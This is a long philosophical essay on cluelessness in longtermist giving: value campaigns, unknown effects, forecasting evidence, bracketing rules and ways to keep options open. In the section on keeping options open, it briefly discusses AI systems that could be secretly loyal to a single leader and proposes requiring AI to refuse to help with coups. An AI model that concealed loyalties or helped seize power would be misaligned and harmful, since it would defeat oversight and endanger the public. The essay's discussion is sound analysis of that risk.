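It can be unclear whether an attempt to change values does more good than harm, even when its goal is plainly good and it usually works. Suppose a campaign makes indifferent rulers 11 percentage points less likely, kind rulers 10 points more likely, and cruel rulers 1 point more likely. If kind rulers are one unit better than indifferent ones, the campaign does harm in expectation when cruel rulers are more than ten units worse than indifferent ones.

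### When we can trust a judgement

We eat sandwiches even though one might kill us in some way nobody has thought of. The decision to eat one meets DiGiovanni's two conditions for trusting everyday decisions: we understand the mechanism, and we have a record of success in similar cases.

Value interventions partly meet these conditions in the short run. A charity that teaches pupils about future generations can ask them a year later what they remember. A campaigner for a constitutional clause can draw on Freitas-Groff's evidence that laws often last for a century. A company that trains an AI system can test its behaviour before releasing it. But these checks mostly concern whether the intervention changes values or rules as intended, so they bear on implementation robustness. They provide little evidence about whether the change makes the far future better.

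To predict the long-run effects of changing values, we would have to understand how values affect civilisations that may include digital minds, settle other stars and meet aliens. We have no record of making such predictions successfully, and people have changed their minds about which efforts do good. For example, early efforts to warn the public about dangerous AI seemed clearly good, but they may have inspired people to found the companies now racing to build it.

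Cases like this don't always show that people overlooked a consequence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" by 2011, so some of those who issued the warnings may have known about the danger and misjudged its size. A donor who tries to think of every consequence could make the same error.

Unawareness is *determinative* when whether an act does more good than harm depends mainly on possibilities the person deciding doesn't know about or can't grasp. Someone choosing a present for an old friend is unaware of many things, but few of them matter to the choice. By contrast, when someone funds research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth for the sake of all future beings, whether this does more good than harm may depend on possibilities they are unaware of, such as how the technology affects wars over resources and which other technologies it helps make permanent.

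A single discovery could change this. Suppose we learned that civilisations that would do more harm than good nearly always destroy themselves before they industrialise. Since humanity has already industrialised, we would have a strong reason to expect its survival to be good, however much else we had overlooked. To justify the campaign in the same way, the donor would need an equally general reason to expect concern for animals to turn out well. The best candidate is the claim that powerful beings treat weaker ones better when they care about them, but Reversomelas is an example of how it could fail.

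### Do unknown effects cancel?

A natural reply is that unknown harms and unknown benefits are equally likely, so they cancel in expectation and we can go by what we know. MacAskill takes this view of the unpredictable effects of changing who is born. Michael Dickens, who replied to DiGiovanni in 2026, applies it to unknown effects in general.

Dickens imagines that Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects. She is right-handed, so the pile on the right may be bigger, but English speakers read from left to right, so she may have started on the left. Dickens thinks we should expect the piles to balance on average, though their actual weights almost certainly differ. If Alice then takes a pebble from the left pile, he would guess that the left pile is still heavier, because a randomly chosen object is more likely to come from the larger pile.

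A commenter objected that the pebble is much better evidence than Alice's handedness, so Dickens can rely on it without assuming that the earlier reasons cancel. A faint wind that blows a little dust from one pile to the other would be a better test. If the earlier reasons cancel, the dust should be enough to make us bet on the pile that gained it. Many people with strong evidence on both sides wouldn't bet, and the donor's evidence is more like theirs. New technologies have often caused unforeseen harms, which is a reason to fear that the consequences we're missing are bad. But people also tend to notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, which is a reason to think we have counted too many harms.

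DiGiovanni adds that the symmetry wouldn't last. If a donor starts by assuming that the unknown effects cancel exactly and then learns about Reversomelas, the discovery should change their view of what other effects they might have missed. It might mean that harms are more common than they thought, or that they have been unusually thorough in looking for harms. These two possibilities are unlikely to balance exactly. One critic replied that if a discovery reveals a bias, we should correct our estimate and act on the new one. That works when the direction of the correction is clear, but DiGiovanni denies that it is.

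### Giving the unknown a value

Greaves and MacAskill suggest giving the catch-all a probability and a value, like any other outcome. They compare failing to think of a possibility with lacking any other kind of information. A choice can be rational given what we know even if we would choose differently once we knew more.

They are right that nobody can blame the medieval altruists for not foreseeing factories. But the donor still has to choose a value for the catch-all, and whether the campaign's expected value is positive may depend on that choice. Suppose the outcomes the donor knows about have a total probability of 80% and the catch-all has the other 20%. If the campaign is worth 0.05 on average in the known outcomes and c on average in the catch-all, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × c. This is positive only if c is above −0.2. If c could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the donor needs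 a reason to rule out values from −1 to −0.2 before concluding that the expected value is positive.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose looking for such a reason in how unforeseen consequences turned out when people made similar decisions in the past. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who can't foresee the next two centuries but might correctly guess that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and cooperative institutions are worth promoting. Some of these are values, so the example is encouraging for people trying to change values.

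DiGiovanni replies that the two centuries after 1800 were a fairly easy test. People stayed on Earth, and their welfare still depended on human biology and familiar social and economic forces. Even so, a stable and prosperous civilisation built factory farms, and someone who counts the animals in them may doubt that the altruist of 1800 would have made things better overall. Past cases are some evidence, but to use them the donor has to say which ones resemble a campaign whose effects depend on digital minds and space settlement.

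### How far ahead people can forecast

Dickens also argues that we can make better guesses than we can justify. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. He thinks someone might use Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, to prove a similar result about limited knowledge. If we can see only a small square of the grid, and the cells outside it are random, he expects we could still predict better than chance whether the whole grid will contain more "good" patterns than "bad" ones.

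He is probably right about the grid, but the random cells outside the square favour neither kind of pattern, and his opponents deny that the unknown part of the future is neutral in this way. Mathematicians also find out whether many of their hunches were correct, which trains their judgement, whereas nobody has yet checked a hunch about the next million years.

Dickens places forecasts on a spectrum from dice, through world politics, to the far future, and sees no reason to draw a line beyond which guesses become worthless. Lewis's forecasts covered about a year, but there is now better evidence about longer periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The 1997 forecasts also covered which borders would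 change.

A follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well people distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

These scores are far better than chance, and the specialists on nuclear weapons did almost as well at 25 years as at five. Accuracy doesn't always collapse after five years, though Kruus's use of Tetlock's earlier work might suggest that it does. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the earlier project's main forecasts didn't go beyond five years, so it couldn't show that longer forecasts were futile.

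However, Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They also list several limitations, including small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think. Only three of the 23 places in the nuclear forecasts, India, Pakistan and North Korea, acquired weapons. On average, specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of doing so within 25 years, but it didn't. If every question had been as hard as the one about Iran, Tetlock and colleagues think the specialists' knowledge would have been almost useless.

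The commentator Daniel Treisman suggests that long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs the technology and a motive, and specialists can check for both, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. The effect of people's concern for animals on distant civilisations is probably more like a border change, except that nobody can look back at earlier cases.

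Another commentator, Paul Poast, notes that governments would rather know how a policy would *change* the odds of a nuclear Iran than what the odds are. Donors have the same need. Someone could correctly predict that most people in 2400 will be vegetarian without knowing whether a campaign today raises or lowers the chance of that by one in a million, or whether widespread vegetarianism would be good.

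We have been able to learn little so far from long-range forecasts about bigger questions. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that many past ones were too vague to score. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and skilled generalist forecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. At least one group's best guesses must have been well off, but we can't yet tell which group's.

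### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West offers a way to estimate how likely we are to change our minds. He points out that people often already know the facts behind a surprising argument. For example, a campaigner against beef may know all the facts behind the small animal replacement problem but not have spent enough time thinking to put them together.

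West assumes that we can't predict which way further thought will move our estimates. If we could, we should have moved them already. Let v be the current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and R the expected squared distance between this estimate and the one we would reach after unlimited thought. A standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that more thinking would reverse the sign:

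P(reversal) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + v<sup>2</sup>/R).

If R is 1, the chance is at most 10% when v is 3, but the limit rises to 80% when v is 0.5, which gives little reassurance.

To estimate R, West looks at how much recent thinking has moved the estimate. He expects people to start with the points that seem most important, so later changes should usually be smaller. The chess program Stockfish does something similar. In one of West's examples, its preferred move changed in the 16th and 18th rounds of search, and it stopped at the 20th, when its choice had stayed the same for three rounds.

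This helps a donor who keeps finding new objections. If each month of research moves the estimate less than the last, it may be time to decide. But the formula needs a precise v, and DiGiovanni denies that the donor has one. A commenter also pointed out that chess programs judge positions well because they have learned from huge numbers of similar games. West accepts that estimates of R deserve some scepticism. He also says that the limit may turn out to be large, and that it covers only what we could work out from facts we already have. People in 1800, for example, could not have worked out from the facts they had that digital minds might exist.

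### Everyday choices

Richard Ngo objects that we face the same difficulties in ordinary life. Nobody has a complete model of a job offer or a marriage, and people still choose sensibly. Unawareness concerns what our models leave out, so Dickens returns to the sandwich example and asks how we can know that our model of sandwiches leaves out less than our model of the far future.

DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Nearly every sensible way of filling them in leaves the sandwich safe, but whether the campaign is good or bad depends on how the far future is filled in. This seems right about sandwiches, since any common hidden danger would have shown up by now in the people who eat them.

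It is harder to say where comparisons start to fail. Planning a child's education is less certain than eating lunch, and a charity's ten-year plan is less certain still. DiGiovanni can't give an exact point, but most useful distinctions have vague boundaries. To defend the campaign, the donor has to show that comparisons still work when the case for it depends on effects over thousands of years, which are far less certain than the effects of eating lunch.

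### Simulated altruists

Perhaps people who act despite their unawareness eventually learn enough to overcome it. In July 2026, Dan Pandori posted *The Learning Trap*, a set of simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, designed, ran and wrote up the simulations. Pandori chose the line of criticism and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, agents choose 500 times between a safe option worth 0 and ten projects, about half of which are harmful. Each time they choose a project, they receive a noisy signal of its value. One agent uses precise probabilities. The other two both use the same wide range of probabilities. When they can't rank the options, one always takes the safe option and the other picks at random among the options that maximality permits.

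Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 units on average and the random picker about 670, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cautious agent treated the safe option as the default, so it never tried a project, never learned which ones were good, and earned nothing. Imprecise beliefs alone did not lower earnings.

In the second simulation, the agents chose once and got no feedback. Acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The average over 200,000 trials was +0.001, which is within the margin of error. This supports DiGiovanni, at least where the evidence really is symmetrical.

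The third simulation compares staying in a familiar area, worth 1 unit per period, with exploring an unfamiliar one. A single visit reveals whether the new area is good or bad. If it is good, it is worth 2 units per period. If it is bad, the agent loses 50 units and goes home. With 10 periods, exploring is better only if the chance of a good area is above 84%. With 100 periods the threshold is 34%, and with 500 it is 9%. An agent who can only narrow the chance to between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if the future is long enough, even by the standard of maximality.

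DiGiovanni replied in the comments on Pandori's post that he had never recommended inaction as a default, and that people who can't rank acts by their impartial effects can still choose for other reasons. He also objected that people can discover some new considerations without discovering all those that could change the sign, and pointed out that nobody knows how many periods there are.

The third simulation also limits the loss from a mistake to 50 units, however long the future lasts. The loss from a mistaken value intervention may have no such limit. Suppose a bad visit locks in a mistake that reduces every later period from 1 unit to 0. Over T periods, exploring gains T units if the area is good and loses T units if it is bad, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a good area is above 50%, regardless of how large T is.

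## Setting aside the effects we cannot judge

A donor who can't tell how bednets will affect the next thousand years still knows that they protect children from malaria. It seems reasonable to decide based on that benefit and set aside the long-run effects. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) turns this idea into a precise rule called *bracketing*.

Unlike the argument from washing out, bracketing applies even if the long-run effects are enormous. It also differs from discounting distant events, because it sets aside effects we cannot judge, and a nearby effect can be harder to judge than a distant one.

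The paper's main example simplifies Mogensen's choice between the malaria charity and Make-A-Wish. Bednets are worth 10 to one child, and a wish is worth 1 to another. The future is worth −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. Granting the wish leaves the chance of running out at 30%. Saving a life might make that chance anywhere from 30% to 80%, because of the effects on population. The wish has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6, while the bednets' expected value ranges from −60 to 15. Maximality permits either donation. But if we set future generations aside, the bednets are the better choice, because they are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

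### Two versions of the rule

*Bottom-up bracketing* compares the options separately for each beneficiary, meaning anyone the options might help or harm. It drops everyone for whom the better option depends on which function in the donor's representor is used, then adds up the expected values for those who remain.

*Top-down bracketing* looks for groups whose total welfare we can compare using the functions, and keeps those we can't enlarge without losing the comparison. If at least one of these groups favours an option and none opposes it, the donor should choose that option. If the groups conflict, the rule doesn't recommend an option.

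Both versions favour the bednets, but they give different answers in another of the paper's examples. This example has three beneficiaries, whom we can imagine as a hen, a pig and a trout. A donor must choose between grants A and B, whose results depend on whether parliament passes a bill. The donor has no idea how likely that is, so the representor includes every probability from 0 to 1.

| | Hen | Pig | Trout | Total |
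|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A, bill passes | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Grant A, bill fails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Grant B, bill passes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Grant B, bill fails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A is certainly better for the hen. It is better for the pig only if the bill has more than a two-thirds chance of passing, and better for the trout only if that chance is below one third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets aside the pig and the trout, and chooses A because it is better for the hen. Top-down bracketing chooses B, because the three animals together get 20 under B and 11 under A whether or not the bill passes.

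According to *statewise dominance*, we should choose an option if it has a higher total in every possible situation. Bottom-up bracketing violates this principle. If the donor could wait for the vote, each animal's prospects would then be clear, and the rule would favour B whatever the result. So before the vote, the rule recommends A to someone who already knows that they would prefer B after hearing the result. This violates the *sure-thing principle*, and *Jim Buhler's quick takes* lists such violations among the challenges facing bracketing.

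An obvious repair is to go by the overall total whenever it gives an answer, and to drop beneficiaries only when it doesn't. Kollin and colleagues reply that the problem returns if we add a fourth animal whose prospects are so unclear that the overall total gives no answer. The repaired rule then favors A again, even though the first three animals still clearly do better under B. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down version.

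The top-down version has its own odd result. Suppose there is a second hen with the same interests as the first. The rule favours A when we consider only one hen and the pig, and also when we consider only the other hen and the trout. Yet it favours B, by 20 to 12, when we consider all four animals. Kollin and colleagues accept this because the pig and the trout together provide a strong reason to choose B that neither provides alone. That seems right, since we know that one of them will get 20 under B, even though we don't know which.

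### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions can rank options in a circle. We can read another of the paper's examples as a choice between three campaigns with two beneficiaries, hens alive today and later animals. The later animals' welfare depends on whether some new farming technology succeeds, and again the donor can't narrow down the probability.

| | Hens today | Later animals if the technology succeeds | Later animals if it fails |
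|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Campaign B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Campaign C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for the later animals, so only the effects on the hens count, and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C is clearly better than A for the later animals, by 8 or 10 units, which outweighs the 2 units by which A is better for the hens. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This cycle arises because the later animals are set aside in the first two comparisons but not in the third.

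Some philosophers, such as John Broome, think the meaning of "better than" rules out circular rankings. Kollin and colleagues reply that their ranking can be about which option to choose, not which is better. Each of the three campaigns also loses to another, so it may seem impossible to choose among them. Kollin and colleagues suggest excluding an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything that option beats. This rule excludes none of the campaigns, so the donor may choose any of them.

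A more practical worry is that a circle exposes the donor to money pumps, which Kollin and colleagues call *value pumps*. Suppose the donor has committed to A, and a fundraiser offers to swap it for A−, the same campaign with a small fee wasted. If the donor refuses, the fundraiser will offer B, and after another refusal, C. The donor reasons backwards. At the last step the donor would choose C over A, so the second step is a choice between B and C, and the donor would choose B. The first step is therefore a choice between A− and B. A− is still better for the hens than B, so the donor takes it and wastes the fee, although refusing every offer would have kept A for free.

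The paper replies that the donor should examine whole plans before bracketing anything. The donor first discards any plan that at some step takes an option whose total is clearly lower than that of another option still available. C's total is higher than A's whether or not the technology succeeds, so this excludes both keeping A and paying for A−. Only B and C remain, and the donor picks B by bracketing. The first stage removes every plan that wastes value, so the donor can't be pumped.

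This works, but it means choosing B when bracketing alone would rank A− above B. Kollin and colleagues accept the conflict because they think clear comparisons of total value should come first. They are less confident about how their rule handles information. Following it might not lead the donor to do research that would make some long-run effects possible to judge, even when that research seems sensible.

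### Who counts as a beneficiary?

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the version that Kollin and colleagues reject. The pseudonymous essay tied with Vinding's for second place in the competition about DiGiovanni's argument. It starts from the idea that altruistic reasons come from individuals. In the example of the two grants, the hen would object to B. Given what the donor knows, the pig and the trout have no objection to either grant. So it seems wrong to overrule the hen and choose B on behalf of animals that have no complaint.

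*Impartial Partially* supports this with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Imagine infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at each level, so a list of levels without names looks the same even though everyone is much better off. The case shows that it can matter who is at which level. *Impartial Partially* accepts that this doesn't by itself justify setting aside people whose prospects are unclear.

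In the results that Aldred and Tremlett published, Mogensen, one of the judges, doubts that the person-centred principle favours A. He suggests calling whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy". Twiggy is the trout if the bill passes and the pig if it fails, and A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. We can take this further and call the other animal "Leafy", who gets 10 under A and nothing under B. Now everyone's prospects are clear, so bottom-up bracketing drops nobody and chooses B by 20 to 11. To defend A, we have to explain why "the pig" picks out an individual with complaints and "Twiggy" doesn't. There is a natural explanation for animals alive today, but the answer is less clear for those who don't exist yet.

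DiGiovanni thinks moments in a person's life are even more plausible sources of reasons than whole persons. The choice matters in a case Toby Crisford raised in a comment on the essay. An act gives him a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a century, and changes the long-run future in unclear ways. Those changes might make up for the injury, so bracketing seems to require him to ignore the victim and have the snack. Impartial Partially replied that if people can still cut themselves on buried glass, their world must be similar enough to ours for us to have some idea whether a bad cut makes a life worse. Buhler then asked whether anyone knows that a snack improves a whole life. If not, bracketing would ignore the snack too. If we counted moments instead, the snack would still count, and perhaps the injury would as well.

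People who will exist only if we choose one of the options are harder to handle. Clifton imagines Alice, who will have a happy life if we do A and won't exist if we do B. If not existing counts as zero welfare, Alice's welfare favours A. But vast numbers of possible people are in a similar position, some favouring A and others B, and we can't tell which side has more at stake. Bottom-up bracketing would keep them all and again give no verdict. We could instead treat existing and not existing as incomparable, so that Alice drops out. But someone who would exist only to suffer terribly would drop out too, and *Impartial Partially* rejects that result.

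*Impartial Partially* accepts that bracketing gives no verdict when real individuals' interests conflict and nobody can weigh them. DiGiovanni agrees that this doesn't refute bracketing, but suspects that its best-motivated versions will give no verdict in practice. Even a malaria donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

Kollin and colleagues suggest treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries instead. A valley in the year 3000 may contain someone whatever we do, and if we can't tell which act would make life there better, we leave the valley out of the comparison. This gives more guidance, but regions don't seem to matter morally, as Clifton admits, since hardly anyone wants to help a valley except for the sake of whoever lives in it.

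The problem also affects near-term work for animals. Farmed hens rarely live more than two years, so most of the hens a new welfare law protects will hatch after it passes. The law will probably change which chicks hatch, if only by changing when farmers buy them. If we leave out every hen that might not otherwise have existed, hardly any are left to count. The donor has to count barns or moments instead of individual hens, or find some way to compare a hen's life with never having existed.

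### The campaign without its long-run rationale

If we can solve that problem for hens, bracketing gives the donor an answer that maximality doesn't. The sweetened campaign was worth 0.01 to hens in the next few years and anything from −0.04 to +0.04 in the long run. Bracketing ignores the long-run effects, so it favours funding the campaign over keeping the money.

But the value of q<sub>2</sub> then has no influence on the decision, and bracketing ignores the donor's main reason for choosing a campaign, counting only how much the campaign helps hens soon. If the donor could spend the same money on better barns, worth 0.02 to hens, bracketing would favour the barns even if they changed nobody's attitudes.

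The donor can't set aside near-term harms just because they are inconvenient. In *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, DiGiovanni discusses a reform that might reduce chickens' suffering by 5% to 30%. It also makes chicken more expensive, so some people eat more fish and shrimp. For each year of suffering by a chicken the reform covers, this might add 0.5% to 25% of a year of suffering among fish and shrimp. The net effect could range from a 29.5% reduction in suffering to a 20% increase. Bracketing doesn't help, because the chickens clearly gain and the fish and shrimp clearly lose. Only the balance is unclear, so the donor can't use either version of bracketing to decide whether the reform is good overall.

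*If wild animal welfare is intractable everything is* distinguishes bracketing, which means setting aside what we can't know, from "spotlighting", which means looking only at the intended beneficiaries. It argues that people use a wide spotlight to judge projects for wild animals, demanding an account of millions of species, but a narrow one for other causes. A donor who counts only hens is spotlighting, whereas bracketing requires the donor to count wild animals too, unless their prospects really are unclear.

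DiGiovanni thinks broad campaigns to widen the moral circle do badly by these standards, even as near-term projects. Their benefits depend on changes in people's behaviour that are hard to predict or control. The people they inspire may also support projects that do more harm than good. He finds it more promising to pay farmers to use pesticides that kill insects less painfully, or to make the slaughter of farmed invertebrates more humane.

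A value intervention with almost no near-term benefit does even worse under bracketing. Suppose a campaign does nothing for hens now, and the donor would otherwise spend the money on a holiday worth 0.001. Maximality permits funding the campaign, but bracketing forbids it because the holiday is the only benefit left once long-run effects are set aside. School lessons about future generations would similarly have to be worthwhile for the pupils themselves.

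There could be exceptions, because bracketing doesn't exclude distant beneficiaries whose prospects we can judge. If a constitutional clause would make life better for people in two hundred years according to every function in the representor, their interests would count in full. But each function has to cover everything else the clause might do to those people. Kollin and colleagues doubt that we can meet this standard by aiming at a lock-in. Even if we could recognise a good lock-in, we might not know whether our efforts would make it more likely.

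### Dropping an effect and giving it no weight

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues against principles like the one behind bottom-up bracketing. He argues that when two options are incomparable for someone, they are not equally good for that person, so a small reason concerning somebody else needn't decide between them. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a particular way of weighing reasons. In their bottom-up version, a person whose prospects are unclear gives us no reason to prefer either option.

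DiGiovanni himself once doubted that a verdict reached this way has much moral urgency. He still cares about the effects he can't judge, and they seem to give him reasons on both sides. Impartial Partially answers with the example of an act that saves a life and has an exactly even chance of causing either an enormous benefit or an equally large harm. We would save the life without hesitation even though the act might cause the harm, so it's unclear why we should hesitate when the chances are unknown.

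With even chances, though, we have grounds for saying that the expected effect is zero. When the chances are unknown and we bracket the effect, we give it no weight in the choice without claiming that its expected value is zero. This exclusion is explicit, and it follows a general test that the donor can't adjust to suit a favourite project, at least once we have settled who the beneficiaries are.

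However, the test is as sensitive to the edges of the representor as maximality is. Suppose the long-run effects of the campaign the donor could fund instead of taking the holiday are worth anywhere from −0.0001 to +1,000. Under bracketing, the donor should ignore these effects and take the holiday. If the donor's lowest estimate rises to +0.002, the effects count in full and the donor should fund the campaign.

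## Interventions said to be predictably good

Under bracketing, the donor ignores the campaign's long-run effects. Many longtermists would rather choose a different intervention, because they think some attempts to improve the far future are much easier to judge than a campaign for one particular value. To judge such an attempt, we have to ask whether its goal is good (outcome robustness) and whether the attempt advances that goal (implementation robustness).

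### Promoting reflection and cooperation

Suppose the donor stops paying for advertisements and instead funds weekend assemblies where randomly chosen citizens hear evidence about animals and discuss it. The organisers don't tell anyone what to conclude.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* contains the best argument for promoting reflection, which is MacAskill's. Someone with slightly mistaken moral views will probably try to preserve them, but someone who reasons about morality in a slightly mistaken way may use that reasoning to find the mistake. A good enough way of reasoning is therefore easier to achieve than good enough values. He makes this point about AI systems, but it applies to people too. Promoting reflection also avoids much of Christiano's objection to fighting over shares, because people with very different values can all support it.

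The assemblies help only if they improve people's answers to moral questions. Suppose people who follow habit are right about half the moral questions that will shape the far future, and people who reflect are right about 60%. If the questions matter equally, reflection does good. But if reflection draws people to an elegant, mistaken theory and they end up right only 45% of the time, it does harm. We can't measure how often either group is right, because we have no list of correct answers to check against.

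*AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours making humanity wiser if there is a way to do it. By wisdom it means moral reflection and philosophical caution more than skill at forecasting. The goal is attractive but vague. More wisdom is good by definition if the word means whatever leads people to act well, but then we don't know which assemblies produce it. We could instead define wisdom as something observable that we know how to increase, such as hours of discussion, but we don't know whether increasing it helps. DiGiovanni mentions twentieth-century dictators who reflected on utopian philosophy. Even if they reflected badly, the donor would have to recognise bad reflection in advance.

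DiGiovanni also suspects that more wisdom or cooperation sometimes makes the future worse. People with bad aims can use knowledge to do harm. Two cruel governments that trust each other could agree to a treaty that AGI enforces for a million years. Without that trust, they might keep each other in check. He accepts that such harms may be unlikely, but thinks the intended benefits may be just as unlikely because they depend on such indirect routes.

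### Keeping options open

MacAskill's essay also proposes ways to delay or prevent irreversible events, such as a dictatorship after AGI. He worries that AI systems could be loyal to a single leader, openly or secretly, or that a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. To prevent this, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and let more than one branch of government oversee it. They could also require AI systems to refuse to help with coups.

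This goal looks better than most, given how cruel a lasting dictatorship could be, but the essay also contains an argument that points the other way. MacAskill suggests that the value of the future may be the *product* of how well people handle several separate challenges, so that one failure can ruin everything. Suppose there are three challenges, and the future is worth 1 if people get all three right and 0 otherwise. If a different group handles each challenge, and each group has an independent 50% chance of getting it right, the expected value is 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.125. If one ruler decides everything and has a 40% chance of getting all three right and a 60% chance of getting all three wrong, the expected value is 0.4.

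This result depends on failure being no worse than an empty universe. If getting all three wrong is worth −1, shared power has an expected value of 0.125 − 0.125 = 0, and a single ruler has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The case against dictatorship therefore assumes that the worst rulers would do something much worse than waste the future. MacAskill doesn't recommend a dictator, and gives several reasons to be wary of concentrating power even in good hands.

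The goal of stopping autocracies from dominating the world is easier to defend than the means. Democracies could try to do this by speeding up their own AI projects, but MacAskill admits that some of his proposals could fuel an arms race. He also warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or even do more harm than good.

MacAskill's more modest proposal is to make commitments explicitly temporary, so that major new laws and institutions would expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

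Suppose a law is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm per generation. If it is permanent, its expected value is zero. Now suppose it expires after one generation, and people renew it with probability r if it is good and s if it is harmful. For the next generation, its expected value is

0.5 × r − 0.5 × s.

If r is 0.8 and s is 0.5, this comes to +0.15. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.6, perhaps because the harmful law enriches people who lobby to keep it, it comes to −0.05. An expiry date therefore helps only if later people are more likely to keep a good law than a harmful one.

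An expiry date can also do harm when the drafters are very likely to be right. If the law has a 90% chance of being good, making it permanent is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per generation. With an expiry date and the more favourable renewal rates, it is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67. This arithmetic supports MacAskill's view that temporary commitments are most useful where we don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space.

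In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a broader goal called viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. People lost in the wilderness may not know where to go, but they can still head for higher ground and look around. For society, the higher ground might include wealth, scientific knowledge, an ability to avoid war, a low risk of catastrophe and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

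MacAskill prefers this approach to designing a utopia, because most past utopias look awful to later generations. He also prefers it to solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up or slow it down. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, he compares the approach to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, where the delegates fixed a process for making decisions and left room to experiment.

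But wealth and knowledge are useful for almost any purpose, including bad ones, just as higher ground would also have helped Richard the bandit find the next village. One of MacAskill's conditions for viatopia is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures, so a flaw in the process could last as long as the process itself. As with the expiring law, open options are valuable only if later people use them well enough to make up for any harm we do in keeping them open.

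### Leaving the choice to later people

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors who don't know what to fund could pay for research or invest their money for later use. Tomasik calls a similar idea "punting to the future". A donor who saves the money can still fund the campaign in ten years and will know more by then. Free information can't lower the expected value of the donor's choice on any single probability function, provided the donor later chooses by that function and nothing else changes.

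Interventions usually change something besides their target. DiGiovanni distinguishes measures with a large footprint, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI development, from measures with a small one, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. A movement can attract people who use its ideas badly. Even saving could do harm if other donors follow the example and save money they would have spent on something urgent.

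The worry about saving is weaker, because spending raises a fairly similar one. A donor who spends the money could just as easily inspire others to spend theirs on something harmful. For one person with a savings account, this looks more like simple cluelessness than the complex kind. DiGiovanni points out that if his argument doesn't apply to cautious measures like saving, impartial altruists should choose them over popular projects to which it does apply.

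However, saving mostly postpones the problem. People in 2126 will know how the first century of advanced AI went, but they will still have to predict the next million years. If they also can't tell which interventions do good, the donor will only have given them more money to spend.

### How doubt spreads between interventions

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people who doubt whether preventing human extinction is good could work on preventing other bad lock-ins instead, such as a permanent dictatorship. There is an argument that this doesn't remove the doubt:

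1. An act that changes the chance of a lock-in also changes the chance of extinction.
2. We can't tell whether a higher chance of survival is good or bad.
3. The effect on extinction may matter more than the effect on the lock-in.
4. So we can't tell whether the act is good or bad.

The first premise is plausible. A treaty that stops any one country from controlling the most advanced AI would also change how much countries rush to build it, which would change the risk that they lose control of it. The third premise is more debatable.

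Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a treaty against dictatorship would make the surviving future 100 units better, so its intended effect is worth 80 units in expectation. Suppose also that the surviving future as a whole could be worth between −1 million and +1 million units. If the treaty changes the chance of survival by up to one in 10,000 in either direction, this side effect could be worth between −100 and +100 units. The total then ranges from −20 to +180, and maximality permits the donor to refuse the treaty. But if the change is at most one in 20,000, the total ranges from +30 to +130, and the treaty is good on every probability function.

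Doubt about whether survival is good therefore makes the treaty's value more doubtful too, but it doesn't always change the verdict. The donor can be completely unsure whether survival is good and still reach the same verdict on the treaty, as long as there is a reliable limit on how much the treaty affects survival. Nobody has such a limit for a treaty that would change who builds the most powerful AI systems.

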